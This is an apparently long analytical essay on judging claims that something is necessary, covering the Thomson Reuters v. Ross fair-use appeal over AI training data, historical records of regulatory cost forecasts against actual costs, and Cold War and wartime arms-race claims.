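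Ross's claims grew as the appeal went on. In its September 2025 brief, Ross said its use of the headnotes had "radically promoted scientific progress" and widened access to justice, according to Law360's *Westlaw Notes Uncopyrightable, AI Company Tells 3rd Circ* (2025). By March 2026, it was telling the court that the government relies heavily on AI models and that fair use in AI training is "paramount" to national security, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026). Ross later also cited a Justice Department statement. Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* reports Thomson Reuters's reply that the statement did not support a fair-use defence.

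The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the ruling on 29 September 2026. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court that Ross had presented the case as being about the future of AI legal technology, when it was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross's memo writers could have drawn their questions from the roughly ten million court opinions Ross had, which anyone may copy, but they used the headnotes because that was easier. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the court's reply: "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." Ross argued that it had taken only 0.08 percent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but the court held that even this was more than Ross needed.

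The answer about ordinary copyright also applies to the appeal to national security, where Ross changed the goal but was still defending the same copying. The armed forces may well need AI models, and those models may need a great deal of text, but that doesn't show that anybody needed 2,243 particular headnotes to build a legal search engine.

Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court for getting "merger" wrong and doing a disservice to fair use. Merger is a necessity test in copyright law. When people can express an idea in only one or a few ways, copyright does not protect the wording, because protecting it would in effect give someone ownership of the idea. The objection has some force, since Westlaw told its editors to be accurate and brief and generally to follow the court's language, which leaves little room for variety. But the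 ruling concerned only headnotes whose wording plainly differed from that of the opinions, so the judge's wording was at least one other way to express each point.

### What Ross means for language models

Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Madigan (2026) gives one view in the title *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. By contrast, *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) lists several ways the case differs from the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Ross's system generated no new text, the headnotes were not very creative, and Ross's product competed more directly with Westlaw. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court stressed that the case was not about generative AI.

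A lawyer can write a legal question from a free court opinion in a few minutes, but no company could commission a replacement for most of the web. A developer of language models could therefore accept everything the court said about how easy such questions are to write and still argue that its own copying was necessary. The developer would have to prove that claim, and nothing in the ruling would help it do so.

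In June 2025, Judge Chhabria rejected the broadest version of the necessity claim in *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which a group of authors sued Meta for training on their books. He called it "ridiculous" to suggest that adverse copyright rulings would stop the technology, since he expected AI companies to find a way to pay. Meta still won the case, but Chhabria thought the authors had a more promising argument for which they had presented almost no evidence. This was market dilution, the theory that a model trained on books can flood the market with competing books and reduce sales of the originals.

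The defendant had the burden of proving fair use in both cases. The defendant Ross lost on market harm because it offered too little evidence, but in *Kadrey* the authors suing Meta lost on that point for the same reason. The burden of proof is a less reliable guide to the outcome than it looks, because a judge may also expect the plaintiff to offer some evidence before taking a theory of harm seriously.

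The dispute over market dilution continues in *In re OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, which was still pending in New York in November 2026. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) describes a brief in which Authors Alliance opposes the theory, partly because a legal rule made for AI would also apply to other technologies. Another 55 outside parties have also given the court their views. Their disagreement matters for the size of *L*, because authors have much more to lose if competing books count as harm than if only copies do.

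### Where the legal tests fit badly

| Test | Who has to prove necessity | What counts as an alternative | What happens if the claim fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | Usually the government that limits a right | A milder measure that works about as well | The court sets the measure aside |
| World trade law | The country that claims an exception | A measure it could reasonably use, even at greater public cost | Other countries call on it to change the measure |
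| GDPR, legitimate interest | The developer | A less intrusive way that works just as well, or less data | Regulators choose a proportionate response |
| US fair use | The person who copied | Material the copier could have made or used without infringing | The copier may owe damages, and a court may order the copying to stop |

The last column matters when someone warns that losing in court would end a technology. Many defendants can pay and carry on, as Anthropic did after settling *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Small companies may close before their case is decided. Ross closed its platform in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit, more than five years before the appeals court ruled.

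A legislature cannot copy the column on burden of proof. Judges could put the burden on Ross because Congress had already given authors exclusive rights and made fair use an exception to them. Parliament or Congress has no such starting point when it is deciding what those rights should be. Putting the burden on whoever wants change doesn't solve the problem either, because both sides may say they are defending existing law. OpenAI holds that copyright law already permits training, so on its view the authors are asking for the change. It is better to ask which mistake would do more harm and which would be harder to undo. Parliament can amend a bad copyright exception after three years, but it cannot give authors back what they lost in the meantime. Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them.

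Courts also have fewer choices than legislatures. A judge in a fair-use case can only rule that the use was fair or that it wasn't. A legislature can permit training but require payment, exempt small companies, or let a rule expire after a trial period, any of which might be a less restrictive alternative.

A court also considers one dispute about past events, using only the evidence that the two parties chose to bring. Policy on frontier models needs forecasts about an industry, and often about other countries. The tests above cover what the claimant could have done instead, so a court can decide a case like *Ross* correctly without learning anything about China. A rivalry claim is about what somebody else will do.

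## The record of claims that a rule could not be met

The third step, before looking closely at the case, is to find how often similar claims have proved true. This base rate gives a starting value for *q*, the probability that X is necessary, which evidence about the particular case can then raise or lower. The record is long, because companies have told American regulators since at least the early 1970s that they could not meet a rule or that it would ruin them.

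Checking the record means comparing an *ex ante* estimate of a rule's cost, made before the rule applied, with an *ex post* estimate, made afterwards. Such comparisons are rare because agencies are seldom required to revisit their forecasts and may embarrass themselves if they do.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, searched for rules with both a decent cost forecast and a decent estimate of the actual cost. They found 25, most of them American rules on pollution and workplace safety. They called a forecast accurate if the actual cost fell within the forecast's range or within 25 percent of the forecast. Forecasts of total cost were too high for 12 rules, accurate for 5 and too low for 2, and they could not tell for the other 6. (The paper's abstract gives 6 as too low, but its table lists that figure for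 cost per unit.) The 2000 journal version covers 28 rules, with 14 forecasts too high and 3 too low.

The results for cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution, are quite different. Eighteen of the 25 rules came from two US agencies, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). In the paper's rule-by-rule list, the agencies' forecasts of unit cost were too high for six of these rules, accurate for six and too low for six. Their forecasts of total cost were too high mainly because the rules achieved less than the agencies expected. For instance, OSHA's consultant predicted that three steel firms would spend about $91 million to meet a 1976 rule on coke ovens. The firms spent $5 million to $7 million, largely because they did not fully comply. This counts as an overestimate of cost, but it doesn't show that full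 compliance would have been cheap.

Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, summarises later surveys, including one by the US Office of Management and Budget in 2005 and one of British rules in 2006. The American survey took nine of its studies from Harrington and colleagues, so it is not fully independent.

| Survey | Rules | Too high | About right | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
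| Harrington and colleagues, total cost | 25 (6 unclear) | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| Harrington and colleagues, unit cost, EPA and OSHA only | 18 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Office of Management and Budget | 40 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| British rules | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

These are almost all government forecasts. In AI debates the forecast usually comes from a company that would have to obey the rule, and industry forecasts, for which the record is smaller, have been less accurate. Simpson describes a 1980 comparison of forecast and actual spending on pollution equipment under five rules. Industry's forecast was too high for four of the rules, and the EPA's for three. In a 1997 study of twelve rules, which concentrated on industry's estimates, all twelve estimates were too high, and eleven were more than double the later figure. When California tightened its limits on car exhaust in the 1990s, the industry expected the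 technology to add $788 to the price of a car, and the state expected $114. A later survey by the state put the figure at $83.

In one of the five cases from 1980, industry did not overestimate the cost, and 12 of the 40 rules in the government's survey cost more than the agency had forecast. *Not Too Costly, After All* (2004), by the campaign group Public Citizen, therefore overstates the record when it asserts that actual costs have never reached industry's forecasts and have rarely, if ever, reached those of the agencies.

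### Why forecasts miss

The best-known cause of error is innovation. A regulator often has to show a court that companies can meet a rule, so it names an existing technology and estimates its cost. Companies may comply in any way they like, and they use the named technology only if they find nothing cheaper.

Harrington and colleagues give four other causes. Agencies misjudge how much pollution there is to remove. For example, a consultant doubled the estimated cost of a 1972 rule by assuming that workers were breathing far more asbestos than they were. Agencies also soften rules at the last minute without updating the estimate. Sometimes they deliberately forecast the highest plausible cost, because a low forecast is easier to attack in court. Finally, companies complain loudly when an estimate is too low, but hardly anyone complains when it is too high, so agencies correct underestimates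 more often than overestimates.

Delays make it harder to compare forecast costs with actual ones. While governments negotiated limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer, companies spent two years searching hard for replacements. In 1986 nobody could produce the refrigerant HFC-134a commercially, yet from 1991 most new American cars used it in their air conditioning. If governments had imposed the limits at once, the cost would probably have been closer to the first forecasts. A company's warning can therefore turn out to be false because it persuaded governments to allow more time. Extra time is not always enough, though. US states introduced a stricter system of exhaust inspections years late, and it still cost more per car than the EPA had expected.

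Agencies overestimated costs most consistently for flexible rules. Eight of the 25 rules used prices or tradable permits, and agencies overestimated the cost of seven of them. Harrington and colleagues suspect that their sample exaggerates this pattern, because economists write most of the follow-up studies and favor such rules.

All these figures leave out indirect costs. Agencies do not estimate the investments that companies abandon because of a rule, or the inventions they never make. Models of the whole American economy suggested that such effects make the long-run cost of regulation 30 to 50 percent higher than what companies spend on complying. But a study of 11 industries found that a dollar of reported environmental spending raised total costs by only about 80 cents, because firms saved money elsewhere. Neither result can be attributed to a particular rule. In AI debates, the main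 complaint is usually lost innovation, which the cost studies can neither confirm nor refute.

### Why frequent overestimates may not be a bias

Suppose an agency forecasts that each of ten rules will cost $10 million. Nine cost $5 million, and the tenth costs $55 million. The agency's forecast is too high for nine of the ten rules, yet together they cost the $100 million it predicted.

Simpson argues that the costs of real rules probably have this lopsided shape, because total cost is roughly the cost per factory multiplied by the number of factories, and both are occasionally large. If Simpson is right, most forecasts will be too high even when forecasters are right on average.

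Averaging the ratio of forecast to outcome is also misleading. If a rule is equally likely to cost 50 or 150, the best forecast is 100. That forecast will be either twice the outcome or two-thirds of it, and the average of those ratios is 1⅓, which wrongly suggests that the forecast exaggerates costs by a third.

Simpson therefore tried a different test, fitting a straight line that predicts actual cost from forecast cost for 18 rules. If forecasts are right on average, the line should start at zero and have a slope of one. The slope was 0.948, with a standard error of 0.084, and the starting point was not distinguishable from zero. The test therefore found no bias, but it could easily have missed a real one because it covered only 18 rules, eight of them Dutch and only one from the EPA. *Do regulators overestimate the costs of regulation?* (2015), the published version, warns against treating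 the result as strong evidence that forecasts are unbiased. Some of the errors were clearly large, with forecasts ranging from about a fifth of the actual cost to eleven times the actual cost.

A newer review, *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021), examined 28 studies of 13 EPA rules and also reached no conclusion about whether cost forecasts tend to be too high or too low. The agency had probably overestimated unit costs for four rules, at least for some of the businesses affected, and underestimated them for at least two. For ten of the 13, companies complied in ways that the EPA had not expected. The journal version, *A Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (2023), identifies the most common causes of error as neglecting innovation and misjudging what would have happened without the rule.

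Regulators can also expect too much innovation. In its 2010 rule on renewable fuels, the EPA assumed that companies would soon make large amounts of ethanol from grasses and farm waste. They did not, and the agency had to lower the required amounts.

The surveys suggest that a new forecast of very high costs for a rule is more likely to be too high than too low, especially if it comes from the industry concerned. But if costs are as lopsided as Simpson thinks, halving every forecast would be a mistake, because occasionally a rule does turn out to be very expensive. Counts like these also do little to show why a warning failed or came true. Explaining that requires looking at individual cases.

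### Vinyl chloride

Manufacturers make PVC plastic from a gas called vinyl chloride. In January 1974, B. F. Goodrich reported that workers from one of its plants had died of a very rare liver cancer. Until then, the industry had allowed 500 parts per million (ppm) of the gas in the air its workers breathed. OSHA lowered the limit to 50 ppm in April and announced in October that it would lower it again to 1 ppm, about the lowest level that instruments could detect.

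The manufacturers sued. Clark (1975), in *Society of the Plastics Industry v. Occupational Safety and Health Administration*, recounts that they argued, among other things, that they would never reach 1 ppm by engineering. In the report they relied on, a consultant doubted whether PVC plants could average less than 10 to 15 ppm. The consultant also forecast that the price of vinyl chloride would rise from 7.41 to 7.69 cents a pound if its makers had to reach 2 to 5 ppm, but to 12.71 cents if they had to reach the lowest detectable level. The court upheld the rule and, according to ELR's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld*, treated the question of whether the industry could comply "almost cursorily".

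Twenty years later, the Office of Technology Assessment (1995) found in *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* that the main companies had complied within 18 months. They had spent $228 million to $278 million, while the most credible forecast had put the total cost at about $1 billion. Most of what they did was predictable, such as fixing leaks and improving ventilation. But within a year of the rule, one firm had begun selling a "stripping" process that nobody had foreseen, which reduced exposure and improved production.

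The manufacturers' claim was slightly less wrong than this suggests. The rule let companies use respirators wherever engineering could not achieve 1 ppm, and Clark agreed that plants would not soon reach that level for every job. The claim was wrong partly because the manufacturers had attacked a stricter rule than the one OSHA wrote.

OSHA's 1978 lead rule also appears among the overestimates, but it went very differently. It gave battery recyclers five years to cut the lead in their air to 50 micrograms per cubic metre, and OSHA expected new smelting methods to help. The only American smelter using one of those methods went bankrupt, and another was still "on the horizon" in 1994. By then most plants exceeded even the old limit of 200 micrograms. Companies had spent at most $20 million on equipment, against a forecast of about $150 million in the same dollars, because they mostly handed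 out respirators and improved hygiene instead. The amount of lead in workers' blood did fall. OSHA's cost forecast was far too high, but those who had doubted that engineering could reach the limit were largely right.

### Sulphur dioxide

In 1990 Congress decided to cap sulphur dioxide emissions from American power stations to reduce acid rain, and to let the stations trade permits, each covering one ton. Industry had forecast costs of up to $1,500 a ton. A permit sold for $75 in early 1997 and about $150 in early 1999. Environmentalists have cited the gap between the forecast and the permit prices ever since.

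The tenfold gap comes from comparing the highest industry figure with a permit price. Harrington and colleagues report that a fairer comparison is between a forecast permit price of $250 and an actual price of about $125, which makes the forecast double the outcome. The total cost of the early years was in line with expectations. Later studies put it at $726 million and $832 million for 1995, within the range of $450 million to $860 million forecast for the EPA in 1990. A permit's price reflects the cost of removing one more ton, so it can be low even when power companies have already spent heavily on equipment.

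Some of the savings came from engineering. Scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, caught about 95 percent of it instead of the expected 80 to 85, and operators found that old boilers could burn a mixture with 40 percent low-sulphur coal instead of 5. Permit trading rewarded small improvements like these. Other savings came from changes unrelated to the law. Railway deregulation, for example, had made low-sulphur coal from the West cheaper to transport. Together, these changes would have cut emissions by about two million tons anyway.

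In a more recent example with the same difficulty, the EPA forecast in 2011 that its limits on mercury from coal plants would cost $9.6 billion a year. Legal Planet's *(Mis)Estimating Regulatory Costs* cites later expert estimates of about a quarter and an eighth of that amount. An industry group's estimate was only slightly above the higher of these. But many coal plants closed in those years as natural gas became cheap, and nobody can say exactly how many closed because of the rule.

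### Car exhaust

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel in the exhaust of new cars by 90 percent by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by the same percentage a year later. Congress set these targets to protect health, knowing that the industry had no proven way to meet them. General Motors warned that fitting catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases, to all its 1975 cars might stop production completely.

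The EPA refused to postpone the deadline in 1972. The next year a federal appeals court, in *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus*, ordered the agency to reconsider, partly because wrongly refusing a delay could do more harm than wrongly granting one. The EPA then allowed an extra year and set milder interim limits. General Motors fitted converters to most of its 1975 cars anyway. Production continued, and the new models used less fuel than the old ones because the converters cleaned the exhaust, which let engineers tune the engines for economy.

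But the original deadlines slipped by much more than a year. The limit on unburnt fuel took full effect in 1980 and the one on carbon monoxide in 1981. Congress relaxed the limit on nitrogen oxides in 1977, and new cars did not have to meet roughly the original figure until the mid-1990s. The carmakers were wrong to say that the limits could not be met. They were closer to the truth in saying that the limits could not be met by 1975, although Honda had already built a small engine that met that year's limits without a converter. Both sides can cite this case honestly, depending on whether they count the date as part of the goal.

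### Nuclear weapons without test explosions

The United States last exploded a nuclear weapon in September 1992, and Congress imposed a moratorium on testing soon afterwards. Directors and senior scientists at the weapons laboratories had long argued that they could not vouch for the reliability of ageing warheads without test explosions.

The government paid for a substitute for test explosions, a programme called stockpile stewardship. The laboratories take warheads apart to look for decay, simulate explosions on some of the world's fastest computers, and run experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction. The laboratory directors report each year on whether they need to resume testing, and for three decades they said they did not. In 2012 a committee of the National Research Council concluded that the country could keep its weapons safe and reliable without explosions, provided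 it kept paying for the people and equipment.

That proviso matters because the programme costs billions of dollars a year. Its giant laser, the National Ignition Facility, opened years late and far over budget. In 2022, about a decade later than planned, it first produced more energy from fusion than the laser delivered to its target. The claim that the rule could not be met was wrong, but a claim that meeting it would be expensive would have been correct. Scientists also check their simulations against data from more than a thousand earlier explosions, so the substitute may work much less well for a radically new design. The evidence that it works for the old warheads is expert judgement, because nobody has exploded one to check.

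### Apps after the GDPR

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, took effect in May 2018, after two years' notice. Critics had warned that its duties would fall hardest on small firms. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half.

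The disappearances probably mattered less than they sound, because many of those apps had few users. The fall in new apps is more worrying. Nobody knows beforehand which apps will succeed, so halving the number of new apps loses some that would have been popular. Using a model of the app market, Janssen and colleagues estimate that the law reduces both app use and the value of apps to consumers by about a third in the long run.

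That figure is less certain than the counts because it depends on the model. The counts are also uncertain, because the GDPR affected developers worldwide at the same time, leaving no clean comparison group, and Google tightened its own technical requirements for apps in 2018. The study also doesn't measure the value of the privacy that people gained. Even so, it is hard to attribute all of such a large effect to other causes. A study of compliance spending would have missed it, because a developer who never launches an app spends nothing on complying.

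### New drugs after 1962

Until 1962 an American drug company had to show only that a new drug was safe. After thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, Congress also required companies to prove that a drug works and to wait for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve it before selling it.

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman counted new drugs before and after the 1962 drug law. Companies introduced about 42 a year from 1951 to 1962 and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman blamed the law for the whole drop and found little sign that it had kept useless drugs off the market. He estimated that, on balance, the law harmed patients about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on drugs would.

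Critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and that minor variations on existing drugs accounted for much of the decline. To better estimate what would have happened without the law, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser. Between the early and late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Something other than the American law was clearly making discovery harder in both countries, but the law seems to have made the American decline worse.

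Peltzman's view of the benefits has held up less well. The FDA reviewed drugs that companies had introduced before 1962, and by 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Patients had been paying for those, and some had presumably gone without a treatment that worked. The warning that the law would reduce innovation was partly right, but the fourth premise still failed, and hardly anybody now proposes selling drugs without evidence that they work.

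### Nuclear power

American nuclear plants finished in the 1980s cost several times as much per unit of capacity, adjusted for inflation, as those finished in the early 1970s. The industry had complained for years that new safety rules were making its plants unaffordable, and utilities cancelled dozens of them. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, regulators required changes to half-built plants, so utilities had to tear out finished work while interest accrued on their loans.

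It is less clear how much of the increase came from regulation. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates and colleagues, 2020) traced more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around a reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. Large public building projects also tend to cost more than planned whatever the regulator does. Harrington and colleagues contrast these projects, where the agency and its contractors both benefit from a first estimate low enough to win approval, with regulation, where companies protest if a forecast is too low.

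The industry's warning was therefore partly right about nuclear power, but it didn't hold for electricity in general, since utilities could and did build coal and gas plants instead. People who broaden the goal from nuclear power to electricity should also count the air pollution from the coal.

### What separates the two groups

In each case where the warning proved wrong, a substitute was on sale or under development, though it was rarely ready when the argument began. These substitutes were converters, low-sulphur coal and simulations. Proof that a drug works has no real substitute, because someone has to give the drug to patients and wait. This suggests a difference between rules that require a result and rules that require a procedure. Engineers can find a cheaper way to emit less sulphur, but a company that must complete a trial has fewer ways to save money. Rules requiring safety tests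 of AI models look more like the second kind.

Time helped when companies knew the target early and it did not change. Power companies had more than four years before the first sulphur limits applied. Carmakers needed about a decade to do what Congress had wanted done in five years. Nuclear plant builders had the most difficulty because the requirements changed during construction.

Flexible rules let companies comply in cheap ways that forecasters had missed, such as trading permits or using respirators where ventilation fell short. Flexibility can also conceal failure, as it did with lead, where respirators became the main way to protect workers instead of the last resort.

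The clearest difference is in who bore the burden. Goodrich, General Motors and the power companies were large, established businesses that could pass much of the expense on to their customers, and economists could later ask them what they had spent. In the cases of apps and drugs, much of the burden fell on developers who never started and patients who never got a treatment, and none of them appear in a company's accounts. Some of the apparent difference between the two sets of cases may therefore come from how people measured the burden. The vinyl chloride rule might seem less successful if someone had looked for plastics firms that never opened because of it.

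Seven cases chosen because they are well known cannot show that a pattern holds generally, and the case of lead is an exception, since those companies had five years and several ways to comply. The cases do suggest how much initial credit to give different claims. When an established company says that it cannot meet a rule at all, *q* should start low, and lower still if the rule requires a result but lets companies choose the method. When the claim is that a rule will cost a lot, it is usually reasonable to believe that costs will rise but to doubt the stated amount. The claim that a rule will keep newcomers out deserves the most initial credit, even though it is the hardest to prove because those newcomers are not yet there to be counted.

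## The record of claims that a rival would get there first

The companies in the cases above were forecasting their own costs, but someone who claims that a rival would get there first has to forecast what a competitor will do, which the competitor is often hiding. Such claims conflate three questions that can have different answers.

1. Is the rival trying to get X?
2. Will it succeed, and soon enough to matter?
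3. Will its success harm those who held back?

Restraint leads to harm only if all three answers are yes, so the probabilities multiply. If each answer has a 70 percent chance of being yes, given the ones before it, the chance of harm is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent. That can still justify racing if the harm would be terrible and racing would prevent it. But a speaker who proves only that the rival is trying still has to make most of the argument.

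### The German atomic bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and physicists who had fled Europe soon feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. One of them, Leo Szilárd, had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and had tried to keep it secret. Fear of Germany overcame his reluctance, and in August 1939 he and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt. The United States later built the bomb through the Manhattan Project, which cost 0.4 percent of the country's GDP in its most expensive year, according to *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022).

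Germany began a uranium project in September 1939, but Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) argue in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* that it never became a bomb project. Its budget was about 10 million marks, half a percent of what Germany spent on the V-2 rocket. Nobody in the project worked out how a bomb would function, so the army never had a sound basis for deciding to build one. Popp, de Klerk and Reed think Germany might have made a few plutonium bombs if it had begun an all-out effort by about mid-1940, though even then it would probably have failed. The historian Mark Walker is less sure that the scientists did not try to make a bomb. He thinks the answer depends on whether trying means building huge factories or doing what they could with what they had.

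The Allies had some evidence during the war that Germany was not close to building a bomb. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist working in Britain, read the German journals from the war's first few years and found no sign that a large project was occupying scientists. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, noticed a German paper whose publication suggested that the Germans were far behind, but he warned that it could be a deception. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of an American mission searching for German nuclear work, had concluded by November that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time.

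The Manhattan Project carried on, and Makhijani (2025) writes in *The Nuclear Road Not Taken* that it sped up after December 1944 so that the bombs would be ready to use before the war ended. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left that December because his reason for joining had gone. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls asking other scientists why they stayed. Most often they said they wanted to find out whether the theory was right. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Planners had apparently ruled out Germany as the first target as early as May 1943, but the scientists did not know this, according to IEER's *Always the target*.

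The claim that Germany would get the bomb first was false, at least after 1942, when Germany's leaders decided against a large programme. It was still a good reason to start the project. A reader of Belfield's essay objects that people in 1939 had to weigh the chance of a Nazi monopoly on the bomb, however uncertain, and Belfield agrees that the scientists were arguably right at the time. By the end of 1944 that defence no longer held. Nobody had said beforehand what evidence about Germany would be enough to stop the project, and by then it had other purposes and considerable momentum.

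### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Two months later it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In November the Gaither committee, which President Eisenhower had appointed, warned that the Soviet Union might soon have enough missiles to destroy America's bombers on the ground. Eisenhower's opponents used this "missile gap" to attack his limits on military spending, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960.

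At the end of 1957, Air Force intelligence expected 500 Soviet ICBMs by 1960 and the CIA expected 100, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The Soviet Union had deployed two by the end of 1960. Analysts had lowered their forecasts by then, but not nearly enough. The table compares their 1960 forecasts with later evidence.

| Soviet ICBM launchers | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
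|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy forecast | 50 | 200 |
| CIA forecast | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force forecast | 200 | 700 |
| Later evidence | 4, plus the test range | 105–120 by October 1963, plus about 15 at the test range |

The forecasts for 1961 come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the later figures come from the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963), a declassified intelligence estimate. Even the lowest forecast for 1961 was about twelve times too high. The United States had about forty ICBMs ready by then. In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history published by the CIA, Bird and Bird conclude that the gap was in America's favour by 1961 and probably as early as 1959.

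Some analysts had doubts at the time. In April 1960 a working group drawn from several agencies reported that the test range was the only operational Soviet ICBM site. In their joint estimate that August, printed in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the agencies conceded that they could not positively identify any other. They still forecast hundreds of launchers, partly by reasoning about what Soviet planners would want. Army intelligence objected that the failure to find more sites was itself evidence against them. The objection was right, but hard to prove until satellites had photographed most of the places where missiles might be.

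Several parties gained from high estimates of Soviet missile numbers. The Air Force, which made the highest forecasts, wanted money for its own missiles, and Kennedy wanted to win the presidency. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages." When his son asked why, he said the important thing was that Americans believed in Soviet power. For most of this period, the official figures described how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, but the public took them as predictions of how many it would build.

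The Soviet Union was trying to build ICBMs, but it was in less of a hurry than Americans thought, so the claim was badly wrong about timing. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) records that by September 1961 US analysts had concluded that Soviet leaders had probably decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of the cumbersome first model and wait for a better one. Analysts underestimated the shorter-range missiles that threatened US allies in Europe. In 1960 they expected the number of launchers to level off at about 250, but by October 1963 they had found around 675 launch positions, including some for a newer type with a longer range.

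### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. American officials then debated whether to develop the "Super", a hydrogen bomb that could be hundreds of times as powerful as an atomic bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of scientists chaired by Oppenheimer, advised against it that October. Six of the eight members present wrote that the dangers to mankind "wholly outweigh any military advantage", as quoted in Oppenheimer's *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*.

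These scientists accepted that the Soviet Union might build a hydrogen bomb whatever America did. They argued that America's many atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate with, so they were disputing the third question rather than the first. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to build the weapon. The pledge would have been fairly easy to check, because a test would be hard to hide.

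Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, urged President Truman not to renounce a weapon that an enemy was likely to have. He also pointed out in his letter (*Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Atomic Archive) that the atomic bomb had once seemed just as unprecedented. Truman sided with Strauss in January 1950.

This time, the United States did have a rival. A Soviet team was already studying a hydrogen bomb in June 1948, when the physicist Igor Tamm and several students, including Andrei Sakharov, joined the work, according to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*. About four weeks after Truman's announcement, the Soviet government ordered its scientists to build one. The American decision may have hastened the Soviet work, but it did not start it.

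According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990), the Soviet Union first tested a hydrogen bomb with a design like the American one in 1955, three years after the United States. People often describe the race as very close because the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953, soon after the American test of November 1952. The article describes the 1953 device as a large atomic bomb boosted by fusion.

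The claim was right on the first two questions, and the third is still open. Decades later, York judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that Oppenheimer's committee had been basically correct. One reason to agree is that in 1952 the United States also tested an ordinary atomic bomb with the force of about 500,000 tons of TNT, enough to destroy most of a large city. It could probably still have deterred an attack if it had waited to develop a hydrogen bomb. But Truman could not know that the Soviet Union would take until 1955 to develop one, and nobody can say how Stalin would have behaved if he had a hydrogen bomb and the United States did not.

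### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the military to plan how to dispose of its stocks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted to keep some ability to make them, in case an enemy used them first. Most of Nixon's other advisers thought germs were unreliable weapons that added little to a nuclear arsenal. The National Security Archive, which has published documents on the decision, notes that neither Nixon nor his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, mentions it in his memoirs. They may have left it out because they didn't think the country had given up much.

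In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly built history's largest programme to make them. It employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that appeared to do civilian research. An anthrax leak from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979, and the government blamed bad meat. Western governments learned how big the programme was only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989.

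Soviet leaders were also motivated partly by a mistaken belief about their rival. According to Belfield, they believed that the United States was ahead in genetics and assumed that it would cheat on the treaty. The United States had closed its weapons programme by then, but the Soviet government was prepared to break its own promise and did not trust the public American one.

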